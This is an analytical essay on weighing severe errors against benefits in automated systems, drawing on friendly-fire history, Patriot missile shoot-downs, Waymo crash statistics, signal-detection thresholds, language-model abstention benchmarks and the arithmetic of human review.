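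An overly strict safeguard is harder to recognize, because the harm looks like an ordinary enemy success. American forces shot down none of their own aircraft in the Gulf War, and the Office of Technology Assessment credits very restrictive rules, which control of the air had made possible. Critics alleged in 1992 that strict identification requirements had let an Iraqi fighter escape early in the war, and that it later shot down a US Navy jet. The Pentagon replied that it believed, but wasn't certain, that a surface-to-air missile had brought the jet down. Even if the critics were right, one such loss wouldn't show that the rules were a mistake. We would also need to know how many friendly aircraft would have been shot down under looser rules, and with so many coalition aircraft in the sky, it could easily have been more than one.

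### The indirect costs of a severe error

Owskey and the Office of Technology Assessment both list further effects of friendly fire on the troops who survive. Leaders doubt themselves and supervise their units too closely, soldiers lose initiative, and units become reluctant to operate in poor visibility. Some military analysts think these effects do more damage than the direct losses, but the Office of Technology Assessment found no battle in which a friendly-fire mistake had clearly changed the outcome.

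Some indirect harms can be counted. When gunners fired on the American transports over Sicily in 1943, the surviving aircraft scattered, and only about 500 of about 2,000 paratroopers could form an effective force in the drop zone. In Normandy, on a single day in July 1944, American bombers killed 111 of their own side's troops and wounded 490. One division also reported more than 160 cases of combat fatigue, meaning soldiers too stunned to fight. General Eisenhower reportedly swore never again to use heavy bombers to support ground troops, but they were too useful for the ban to last.

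Losses that follow an error belong in *C*. Suppose a hospital switches off an AI dosing assistant for six months after a fatal mistake, and the assistant would have handled 200,000 prescriptions in that time at a gain of $2 each. The pause adds $400,000 to *C*. Losses caused by fear of an error belong in *v*, because they occur even if nothing goes wrong. For example, air forces have kept fighters and air-defence missiles in separate areas to avoid friendly fire, so neither could support the other.

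These effects are easy to count twice. An analyst who gives a friendly-fire death extra weight because it damages morale shouldn't also list damaged morale as a separate harm.

### Was Patriot worth its errors?

In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot intercepted nine missiles, counting one probable success, and mistakenly shot down two aircraft, killing three aircrew. It saved more people than it killed if the nine interceptions saved more than three lives in total, or a third of a life each on average. This would be true even if eight of the missiles would have killed nobody and the ninth would have killed four people.

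The same tally can be used to calculate the break-even rate, at which shoot-downs would kill as many people as the system saved. Each shoot-down killed 1.5 people on average, so 9*L* lives saved would balance 6*L* shoot-downs. If *L* is one, the break-even rate is six shoot-downs in 41,000 flights, or about 15 per 100,000. The actual rate was about five per 100,000.

Counting only lives leaves out other harms. Patriot also destroyed two expensive aircraft, and an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, though the Defense Science Board reports no deaths from that incident. Aircrews who no longer trust the batteries may fly longer routes or give less support to ground troops. The table adds these harms one at a time, using invented values for everything except the three deaths.

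| Harms counted | Total, in lives or their equivalent | Lives each interception must save |
|---|---|---|
| Three aircrew killed | 3 | 0.33 |
| Also two aircraft, worth 5 lives each | 13 | 1.4 |
| Also the attack on the battery, worth 2 | 15 | 1.7 |
| Also lost confidence, worth 5 | 20 | 2.2 |

Patriot's benefits outweigh all these harms if each missile would have killed three people. A complete tally would also include the buildings and equipment it protected. Its expected value before the war was probably higher than an estimate based on the nine missiles, because the coalition was worried about chemical warheads and couldn't know how many missiles Iraq would fire.

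But this tally compares Patriot with no missile defence at all, which nobody was seriously proposing. The realistic alternative was Patriot under closer control by its operators. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight of major actions than they had under the largely automatic procedure of 2003, repairing the IFF equipment, and adding protected corridors for returning aircraft.

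Suppose that closer control would have prevented both shoot-downs but let one of the nine missiles through. Counting only lives, it would have scored 8*L*, and the automatic system scored 9*L* − 3. The automatic system is better only if *L* is more than three:

| Lives saved per interception | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 0 | No Patriot |
| 0 to 3 | Patriot under closer control |
| More than 3 | Largely automatic Patriot |

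If *L* is between a third and three, the automatic system does more good than harm but is still the wrong choice. If closer control would have stopped all nine missiles, it would have been the better choice for any value of *L*.

Nobody knows how many missiles would have got through if operators had had closer control. Crews faced only nine missiles in 30 days, which favours giving operators more control. But they had few other ways to check the system's classifications, so it is unclear whether they would have used more authority well. A heavier attack would strengthen the case for automation. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles and nine had got through under closer control, the automatic system would have been better as long as those nine would have killed more than three people in total.

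### Self-driving cars and human drivers

Self-driving cars are a better test of the method for modern AI, because the alternative, human driving, has a long record of deaths and injuries. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, used that record to argue for early deployment. They compared 500 scenarios, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*. One policy allowed the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and others waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes their finding that, over the long term, the early policy saved more lives under every combination of conditions they explored.

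Part of the argument for early deployment is that cars already on the road improve faster. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* puts American road deaths in 2015 at 35,200. Suppose self-driving cars did a tenth of all driving, which would otherwise cause 3,520 deaths a year. Cars that are 10% safer would save 352 lives a year, or 3,520 over ten years. Cars that are 90% safer would save 3,168 a year. Early deployment would save more lives if it brought the better cars sooner. But if a backlash after an early disaster delayed the better cars by more than about 15 months, it would cancel the whole ten-year gain from the 10% safer cars.

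The driverless cars now on the road are much more than 10% safer, at least in the conditions where they operate. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes on surface streets with those of human drivers in the same areas. The crash counts below are derived from its published differences and percentages. The intervals use Waymo's statistical method for crash rates and assume the human figures are exact.

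| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to judge deaths separately. At a rough national average of one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, so even a record of zero could be partly luck.

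The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Chance variation in those 64 crashes alone means the overall reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%, and the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count adds further uncertainty.

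The two sources differ much more about individual cities. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. They cover different years and kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the IIHS figure may reflect inconsistency in which crashes count as reportable. Waymo's own injury-crash rate is almost the same in Phoenix and San Francisco, at 0.56 and 0.67 per million miles, but the rate it expects from human drivers is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. This difference in the human baseline explains nearly all of the gap between Waymo's 71% reduction in Phoenix and its 90% reduction in San Francisco.

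One objection to the baseline is that average human drivers set too low a standard, because they include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on driving as it is today, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than the newest ones. A group of careful drivers would need an injury-crash rate 82% below the average to match Waymo. A comparison with careful drivers could still matter to a city choosing between driverless taxis and well-trained human taxi drivers, but Waymo knows of no public data that would settle it.

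Other objections concern the data. Human drivers fail to report many crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury figures to compensate. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone involved in a crash and that its airbags open even when the car is empty. The reduction in airbag crashes is just as large, so empty seats are unlikely to explain most of the difference. The lack of freeway data is a more serious problem. Freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, but the IIHS data include no driverless freeway miles. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, so neither result shows how safe the cars are there.

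Cheap driverless taxis might also increase the total amount of driving. Waymo argues that total mileage would have to rise by over 80% before crashes increased. A more direct test is the share of its miles that replace human driving. Waymo's injury-crash rate is about 18% of the human rate, so it reduces injury crashes as long as more than 18% of its miles, counting those driven empty, replace miles people would have driven. A passenger who would otherwise have taken the bus adds miles without replacing any human driving.

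On this evidence, Waymo's cars pass the break-even test on the streets where they have been driving. They add no severe errors on balance, so even a small benefit to passengers is enough. This result can't be extended to other companies' cars, because only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

### Pricing lives, and harm to people who get no benefit

In the artillery and Patriot tallies, both benefits and harms could be counted in lives. When the benefit is money or convenience and the severe error is a death, calculating *v*/*C* requires putting a dollar value on a death, and testing the system can't show which value is right. Suppose a drone delivery is worth $5 more to the customer than a delivery by van, but a crash can kill a bystander. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the break-even rate is one added death in two million deliveries. At $20 million, it is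 one in four million.

Abbas and colleagues leave some harms out of the sum for this reason. They put a price on refunds and wasted staff time, but set a fixed limit on the probability of harms such as a severe clinical error. A system has to meet that limit before anyone considers its net value. They argue that adding a severity score to a sum of money gives a number with no meaningful unit. For costs that have a price but no agreed exchange rate with the benefits, they recommend showing the results for a range of rates, so readers can see whether the ranking changes.

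A fixed limit still implies a dollar value for a death, and that value differs by use. If the limit is one death in ten million deliveries, the $5 service provides $50 million in benefits for each death the limit permits, while an urgent medicine service worth $500 per delivery provides $5 billion. The same limit would forbid medicine deliveries that save one life per million and kill one bystander per five million, even though they save five people for each one they kill. But a company can't get around a fixed limit by exaggerating how valuable its service is, so this approach makes most sense when the estimates of value come from people who profit from deployment.

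The choice remains even if people refuse to discuss prices. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that money spent on identification friend or foe (IFF) systems can't also buy armour or training, which might save more lives. It calls the relative importance of friendly-fire and enemy-inflicted casualties a policy question that is hard even to discuss dispassionately.

Even a correct total may not show who gains and who loses. In the artillery example, if the risk is spread evenly, each of the 200 attackers has a 10% chance of becoming a casualty instead of 15%. A soldier who cared only about his own survival would agree to the close artillery support. But suppose all ten friendly-fire casualties are in a leading platoon of 40. Those men face a 25% risk from their own guns and another 5% from the enemy. Their combined risk of 30% is twice what it would be without the artillery, while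 everyone behind them faces only 5%. The total is still 20 casualties instead of 30, but the leading platoon has good reason to object.

The drone's bystanders are even worse off, since they bear the risk and may never order anything. One response is to choose the option with the greatest net benefit and compensate the people it leaves worse off, although compensation does little for someone who has died. A stricter approach is to require that no identifiable group faces a higher risk than it would without the system. Some highly beneficial systems would fail this requirement, so imposing it can also lead to deaths.

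Waymo's figures suggest that its cars could meet this standard. They had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 86% fewer that injured cyclists, so people who never ride in the cars also appear to be safer. A decision-maker can check other systems the same way by calculating *p* − *q* separately for users, bystanders and any other group the severe error could harm.

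## Setting the threshold at which the system acts

Moving the threshold, the score above which a system acts, trades false alarms against misses and usually requires no retraining or new equipment. Signal detection theory, which radar researchers had largely worked out by 1954, gives a formula for the best setting. That setting depends on how well the scores separate cases that call for action from cases that don't, how common each kind is, and how much worse one mistake is than the other.

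### Two overlapping sets of scores

Suppose an air-defence computer scores every radar contact on its speed, its route and whether it answers IFF. Hostile aircraft usually score higher than friendly ones. But a friendly aircraft that has strayed off its route with a broken transponder can score higher than an enemy flying slowly along an airline route, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

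The textbook model treats each group's scores as a bell-shaped normal curve and gives both curves the same width. Measure scores in standard deviations and put the average friend at 0. The average hostile contact is then at d', the discriminability. If d' is 0, the curves coincide and the score is worthless. If d' is 3, about 7% of each group is on the wrong side of the midpoint between them. These are the available trades at that level:

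| Threshold | Friends fired on | Hostile contacts fired on |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16% | 98% |
| 1.5 (midpoint) | 6.7% | 93% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 84% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 69% |
| 3.0 | 0.1% | 50% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the last column against the middle one for every possible threshold. It runs from the corner where the system never fires to the corner where it always fires. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates a move along such a curve with breast X-rays. If doctors follow up whenever the chance of cancer is above 5%, they might catch 80 of 100 cancers and alarm 20 of 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% might catch 95 cancers and alarm 50 healthy women. Both thresholds correspond to a d' of about 1.7, so the doctors read X-rays equally well in both cases.

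Better evidence raises the whole curve. The usual summary is the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen hostile contact scores higher than a randomly chosen friendly one. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A d' of 3 gives an area of 0.98, which can still be far too low when threats are rare.

### Deriving the best threshold

Let a miss cost 1 and a false alarm cost *c*, the cost ratio. Both costs are measured against what the correct action would have achieved. If a contact has probability *q* of being hostile, holding fire costs *q* on average and firing costs (1 − *q*) × *c*. Firing is the cheaper choice when:

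*q* / (1 − *q*) > *c*

If a false alarm is five times as bad as a miss, the system should fire only when the probability that the contact is hostile exceeds 5/6, or about 83%.

The score has to be converted into that probability. Let *L*(*x*) be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a score of *x* is among hostile contacts than among friends. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the contact is hostile are (hostiles / friends) × *L*(*x*). The system should therefore fire when:

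*L*(*x*) > β, where β = (friends / hostiles) × *c*

For two normal curves of equal width, *L*(*x*) = exp(*d'x* − *d'*²/2). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the threshold:

*x* = ln(β)/*d'* + *d'*/2

The second term is the midpoint between the two groups. The first raises the threshold when friends outnumber enemies or when false alarms are worse than misses. Swets and colleagues credit the general rule to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954. They also point out that β is the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point, so an analyst with a measured curve can find that point without assuming normally distributed scores.

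### An example with 1,000 contacts

Suppose 200 of 1,000 contacts are hostile, d' is 3 and the cost ratio is 5. There are four friendly contacts for each hostile one, so β is 4 × 5 = 20. Its natural logarithm is about 3.0, so the best threshold is 3.0/3 + 1.5 = 2.5.

| Threshold | Friends hit | Threats missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fire | 800 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 1.5 | 53 | 13 | 281 |
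| 2.0 | 18 | 32 | 123 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 62 | 87 |
| 3.0 | 1 | 100 | 105 |
| Never fire | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The midpoint threshold of 1.5 leads to more harm than having no system, because its false alarms exceed the break-even error rate from the previous section. A test of accuracy wouldn't distinguish it from a threshold of 2.5. The system makes about 67 mistakes in 1,000 contacts at either threshold, though most are friends hit at 1.5 and threats missed at 2.5.

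The best setting also misses 62 enemies, nearly a third of the threats, but missing that many doesn't necessarily mean the system is faulty. Lowering the threshold to 2.0 would catch 30 of them, but the system would also act against 13 more friends. At a cost ratio of 5, those 13 errors count as much as 65 missed enemies, so the lower threshold would be worse.

### When threats are very rare

Suppose there are 4,000 friends for each hostile contact, roughly the ratio over Iraq in 2003. If firing on a friend still counts as five times as bad as missing a threat, β is 20,000. The table shows the best result any threshold can achieve with 1,000 threats and four million friends. Never firing would give a total loss of 1,000, one for each missed threat.

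| d' | Best threshold | Friends hit | Threats stopped | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.80 | 3 | 36 (4%) | 980 |
| 4 | 4.48 | 15 | 317 (32%) | 759 |
| 5 | 4.48 | 15 | 698 (70%) | 376 |
| 6 | 4.65 | 7 | 911 (91%) | 122 |

At a d' of 3, the system is almost useless even at the best threshold. It can avoid hitting large numbers of friends only by ignoring nearly everything, and the total harm is 2% lower than if it never fired. Changing the threshold can't fix this. The designer has to find better evidence, or commanders have to use the system only where threats are more common.

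A d' of 5 or 6 is possible for some targets. In 2003, Patriot hit two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights and missed none of nine missiles. That record would correspond to a d' of about 5.2 if its true hit rate was 90%. Nine missiles are too few to establish that rate, and a ballistic missile looks much less like a friendly aircraft than an enemy aircraft does.

### Capping the false-alarm rate

An organisation that is unwilling to say how many missed threats are as bad as one friendly death can instead set the highest false-alarm rate it will accept and catch as many threats as possible within that limit. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best way to do this is to set a threshold on the likelihood ratio, so the ranking of contacts stays the same and only the cut-off changes.

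In the 1,000-contact example, a cap of 1% puts the threshold at 2.33. The system hits eight friends and misses 50 threats, for a total loss of 90. A cap of 0.1% puts the threshold at 3.09, and the system hits about one friend and misses 107 threats, for a total loss of 111. Both caps do reasonably well because they put the threshold close to its best setting.

Like the fixed limits in the previous section, a cap implies a ratio between the harm of a false alarm and the harm of a miss. The 1% cap would be the best choice if a false alarm were three times as bad as a miss, and the 0.1% cap if it were about 30 times as bad. The implied ratio changes with the number of friends per threat. With 4,000 friends per threat, a 0.1% cap allows the system to hit four friends for every threat it encounters, which would be the best choice only if missing a threat were about 34 times as bad as hitting a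 friend. A limit on the expected number of friends hit per month is safer than a limit on the rate, because it forces the threshold to rise as friendly traffic grows.

### Letting the system abstain

The system can also leave uncertain cases to someone else. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for a classifier that may decline to decide. Suppose that referring a contact costs *r*, including the delay and the reviewer's time, and that the reviewer always gets it right. The system should then:

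- fire if (1 − *q*) × *c* is less than *r*
- hold fire if *q* is less than *r*
- refer every contact in between

If a referral is a fifth as bad as a miss and *c* is 5, the system fires when the chance that a contact is hostile is above 96% and holds fire when it is below 20%. In the 1,000-contact example, it fires at scores above 3.02 and refers every contact that scores between 1.5 and 3.02. It hits one friend, misses 13 threats and refers 141 contacts. The total loss is 47, compared with 87 for the best single threshold.

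The gain depends heavily on what happens to those 141 contacts. If the expected harm from each referral, including the reviewer's errors, is more than about 0.48 of the harm from a miss, this band does worse than the single threshold. If it is more than 5/6, no band is worth having, because deciding at once does less expected harm even for the most uncertain contact. Patriot's operators had less than ten seconds in the Tornado case, so referring more contacts to them would have added considerable expected harm.

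### Net benefit and disputed costs

Doctors face the same disagreement about costs, and medical statisticians introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 to deal with it. The method starts from the probability at which someone would choose to act, written *p*ₜ. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. The odds at 20% are one to four, so he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. With *n* cases in all, the score for a test is:

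net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ)

In the air-defence example, *p*ₜ is 5/6, so each false positive counts five times as much as a true positive. The 2.5 threshold gives 138 true positives and five false positives per 1,000 contacts, for a net benefit of 0.113. This is equivalent to stopping 113 threats per 1,000 contacts without hitting any friendly contacts. The midpoint threshold scores −0.081, never firing scores zero, and always firing scores −3.8.

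A decision curve shows net benefit over a range of *p*ₜ, next to the results of acting on every case and on none. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the axes "benefit" and "preference", since *p*ₜ expresses how someone feels about the two mistakes. A study of screening for opioid misuse, *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, uses a range of 5% to 50%. For the 1,000 contacts, a higher range is more useful:

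| Cost ratio | *p*ₜ | Net benefit at 2.5 | Best threshold | Net benefit there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.133 | 1.96 | 0.150 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.113 | 2.50 | 0.113 |
| 20 | 95% | 0.039 | 2.96 | 0.079 |
| 50 | 98% | −0.110 | 3.27 | 0.057 |

People who disagree about how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss can use this table to check whether their disagreement affects the choice of threshold. The 2.5 threshold is better than never firing as long as a false alarm is less than about 28 times as bad as a miss. If half the planning staff think the ratio is 5 and the other half think it is 20, 2.96 is a sensible compromise. It scores 0.097 if the first group is right, close to the best possible 0.113, whereas choosing 2.5 would lose half the available benefit if the second group is right.

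Often nobody has stated a ratio. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, notes that health-care decision-makers are often unable or reluctant to reveal the ratio they apply, or don't know it. The same problem arises when an algorithm helps decide who goes on a no-fly list, one of the uses that *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022) considers. An outsider who knows the threshold can use the formula in reverse to find the ratio it implies. In the air-defence example, the midpoint threshold of 1.5 would be right only if hitting a friend were a quarter as bad as missing an enemy. Few commanders would endorse that ratio if it were written down, but they might approve the threshold without realising what it implies.

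### Combining sensors in combat identification

A real air-defence crew has several kinds of evidence, which may conflict. Written rules of engagement often settle the conflict, for example by allowing fire if one sensor indicates an enemy and none indicates a friend. *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999) proposed replacing such rules with the likelihood-ratio calculation. The study, done for a Pentagon air-defence organisation, illustrated the method with invented figures for sensor performance and costs.

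The example has four sources: IFF, visual observation, a system that recognises aircraft types, and a shared data network. IFF has two possible results and each of the others has three, so there are 54 combinations. Ralston multiplied the sources' likelihood ratios for each combination and ranked the combinations by how strongly they indicated an enemy. A missing IFF reply was 2.25 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend, which is weak evidence. If the other three sources also indicated an enemy, the combined ratio was 2.25 × 5 × 6 × 4 = 270.

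The system needed a ratio of at least 81 to declare a contact hostile, given the assumed severity of each type of error and a population that was 90% friends. Only two of the 54 combinations reached that ratio. The system would label 13% of real enemies and 0.06% of friends hostile. It would label another 65% of enemies "unknown-assume enemy", a warning that would not normally lead to an attack.

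When 99% of contacts are friendly, the required ratio rises to 891, and even complete agreement among the four sources isn't enough. A contact with a ratio of 270 would still have a 27% chance of being friendly. With these sensors, the policy with the lowest expected loss is never to declare anything hostile. Ralston thought this mix could arise after several days of a successful air campaign, which is also when crews may have become used to firing.

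Adding three more mediocre sources helped more than any change of threshold could. With the threshold set to identify half of the enemies, the share of friends the system wrongly declared hostile fell from about 1% to 0.2%. In the normal-curve model, d' rose from 2.3 to 2.9. The improvement depends on the sources making independent errors. If the shared network is repeating an earlier sighting by the same observer, multiplying the two ratios counts one piece of evidence twice.

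Ralston also tried limiting each kind of identification error to 1%, but the system then often gave no identification. He expected measuring the sensors' performance to be the hardest part of using the method, since it varies with range and other conditions. Commanders would still have to rely largely on judgement to decide how bad each outcome would be.

The same reasoning applies to civilians. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) argues that the evidence required before an attack should rise with the humanitarian risk, which in this model means a higher cost ratio. The paper also reports an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties, most of which involved human error. In some incidents the attackers mistook civilians for combatants, and in others they missed signs that civilians were present. A strict threshold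 for identifying an enemy wouldn't prevent an attack on a real enemy standing next to a family, so the system needs a separate estimate of who else would be hurt.

### When the mix of cases changes

If the air-defence system with a d' of 3 kept its threshold of 2.5 when there were 4,000 friends per threat, it would hit about 24,800 friends for every 1,000 threats. The total harm would be roughly 125 times that of never firing. If the system instead used a threshold of 4.8 in the first example, it would miss 193 of the 200 threats.

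Swets and colleagues found that this had happened with blood tests for HIV. Manufacturers set the thresholds for screening donated blood and left them unchanged when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. A false alarm in screening wasted a pint of blood, but in diagnosis it meant telling a healthy person that they might have HIV. The tests were also used on groups whose infection rates ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000, so the best β ranges from about 3,000 to near 1 if the harm from each kind of error is held constant. At a company testing its employees, where the infection rate was 0.3%, the published accuracy figures implied that six out of seven people who tested positive on both the first and confirmatory tests would not be infected.

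Once someone knows the new ratio, the operator can make the correction by putting it into the formula. The correction doesn't have to be exact. In the 1,000-contact example, using a β twice or half the right value raises the total cost by only 6% to 8%, but an error of a hundredfold or more is dangerous.

The change can also be sudden, so a commander who raises the threshold during a quiet week needs a way to lower it when an attack begins, and has to decide in advance what evidence would justify lowering it. If the system lowers its own threshold because it has just identified several enemies, one false identification can make the next more likely.

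### Scores that are not real probabilities

The rule "fire above 83%" works only if the system's scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the contacts it scores at 80% turn out to be hostile. Suppose it gives a contact a score of 90% when the true probability is 70%. It fires, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, when holding fire would have had an expected loss of 0.7.

Calibration and discrimination are separate properties. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer. One separated patients better, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.67 against 0.61, but its probabilities were somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't choose between the models on discrimination or calibration alone, but can compare their net benefit, which reflects both.

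Developers can often repair calibration by using past cases with known outcomes to fit a curve that converts the model's scores into probabilities. *Explainable, modality-adaptive radiomics for MGMT methylation prediction in high-grade glioma* did this for a model that predicts a genetic feature of brain tumours from scans. With the threshold kept at 57.5%, net benefit rose from 0.143 to 0.264, and the number of unnecessary treatments avoided per 100 patients, relative to treating everyone, rose from 4.5 to 13.6. The repair doesn't change the order of the cases, so it can't improve the ROC curve.

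A system's calibration holds only while the base rate stays the same. Suppose a calibrated system gives a contact a 95% chance of being hostile when one contact in five is hostile. If there were instead 4,000 friendly contacts for every hostile one, the same evidence would imply a chance of about 2%.

### Do current AI models know when to abstain?

A language model deciding whether to answer a question faces the same choice as the air-defence system. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence target in the instructions, so that a model answers only if the probability that its answer is right exceeds the target. This would be convenient, because an operator could change the threshold by editing a sentence.

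Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the idea on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a target of 75%, adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The target had little effect even when Moon supplied the probability that the model's answer was correct. Without the added line, all 12 scored worse at the 75% target than a model that never answered.

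Larger models do better, but not reliably. Moon reports an experiment by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more often as the target rose, but at targets of 75% and 90%, all four still scored lower than they would have by never answering. Models also seem to have their own thresholds. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model given no target tended to abstain when its confidence was below about 67.5%.

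The alternative is to keep the threshold outside the model, in ordinary software that reads a confidence score and blocks the answer if the score is too low. Raising the threshold then always reduces the number of answers. The weak point is calibration. When Moon calibrated the scores on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the external threshold at 75% did worse than offering the models the option to abstain. A developer therefore has to calibrate on cases like those the system will face, and recalibrate when those cases change.

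The right threshold also varies from question to question. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores a correct answer as 1, a wrong answer as −*L* and an unnecessary refusal as −*R*. A model should answer if its chance of being right is at least (*L* − *R*) / (1 + *L*). With *R* set at 2, as in the paper's main results, the model needs 50% confidence to answer when *L* is 5 and 94% when *L* is 50.

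A test of 20 recent models used 15,000 questions, half of which a model should refuse because they lack information or contain a false premise. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, while the older GPT-5 answered 61%. But GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 62% of the questions it should have refused, while GPT-5 refused 80%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's overall utility score was slightly lower. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered only 62% of the answerable questions correctly but had the highest utility score because it refused 92% of the others. In a further test of four models, turning on extended reasoning made them more accurate but less likely to refuse. Language models rated how serious each error would be, and people checked a selection of the ratings, so the ranking could change if someone else weighed the errors differently.

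Stated confidence has similar problems. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 frontier models 200 questions and compared their stated confidence with their results. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. However, two models beat the human tester.

The confidence scores may also discriminate poorly on harder work. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least an even chance of resolving, and give a probability for each. On the 87 that remained after an audit, the area under the ROC curve was 0.714, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.8 in the normal-curve model. The d' for all conjectures may be higher, because ChatGPT had already left out the ones it rated as hopeless.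 An air-defence system with a d' of 0.8 would have a best threshold of 4.1 in the 1,000-contact example, and would stop about one threat in 2,500.

### The far tail of the curve

The 4,000-to-1 example relies on the least trustworthy part of the model. With a d' of 6, the model predicts that the system will fire on fewer than two friends in a million. This prediction depends on the bell curve keeping its shape more than four standard deviations from the average, where there may be no data.

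Real scores often depart from the model even near the centre. Swets showed in 1986 that measured ROC curves generally fit normal distributions with unequal widths. Suppose friends' scores are 25% more spread out than the designer assumed. For every 1,000 threats, a system with the threshold of 4.65 would then hit about 400 friends instead of seven, and the total harm would be twice that of never firing.

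A small group of unusual friendly aircraft can change the best policy even more. Suppose that one friend in 10,000 has a faulty track that makes it look exactly like an enemy. Patriot's misclassification of the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile was this general kind of error. The likelihood ratio can then never exceed 10,000, however high a contact scores, because friends produce any given score at least 1/10,000 as often as enemies do. Firing in the example requires a ratio of 20,000, so the best policy changes from stopping 91% of threats to never firing, even though 99.99% of friends behave exactly as the model predicts.

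With four friends per enemy, the same fault would hardly matter, since the required ratio is only 20. The designer therefore has to worry most about rare oddities when threats are rare or false alarms are very harmful. The designer can look for the faults directly, by feeding in broken transponders and corrupted tracks, and can add a second source of evidence that the same fault wouldn't affect.

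Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem, because at a rate of two false alarms per million friendly contacts, a test with 100,000 such contacts would probably produce none. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that when harm is this rare, even a clean result from 100,000 independent trials does little to distinguish a system from one that is twice as safe. A threshold far out in the tail should therefore carry a wide margin of error, even if the formula gives a precise value.

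## Finding out whether a human check catches the error

Many organisations rely on a person to stop the severe errors that the threshold lets through. Let *p* be the rate of severe errors before review, and let *c* be the share of them that the reviewer catches. (In the previous section, *c* was the cost ratio.) The rate after review is:

*p* × (1 − *c*)

If a system makes one severe error in 10,000 uses and the reviewer catches 90% of these errors, one in 100,000 uses still ends in a severe error. If the break-even rate is one in a million, the reviewer has to catch 99% of them.

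A second reviewer may add very little. Two people who each catch 90% of the errors would let through only 1% if their misses were unrelated. But suppose 5% of the errors look normal on the screen, so nobody can catch them. Two reviewers would then let through 5.3%, and a hundred would still let through 5%.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) multiplies the same product by the average harm. It applies this formula to Knight Capital, an American trading firm that installed faulty software in August 2012 and lost $440 million in 45 minutes before its staff stopped the program. In its example, closer human oversight would have cut the expected loss to $74 million, better testing to $45 million, and both together to about $7 million. These results only illustrate the arithmetic, because the paper derives the initial failure probability of 98%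 from a single loss.

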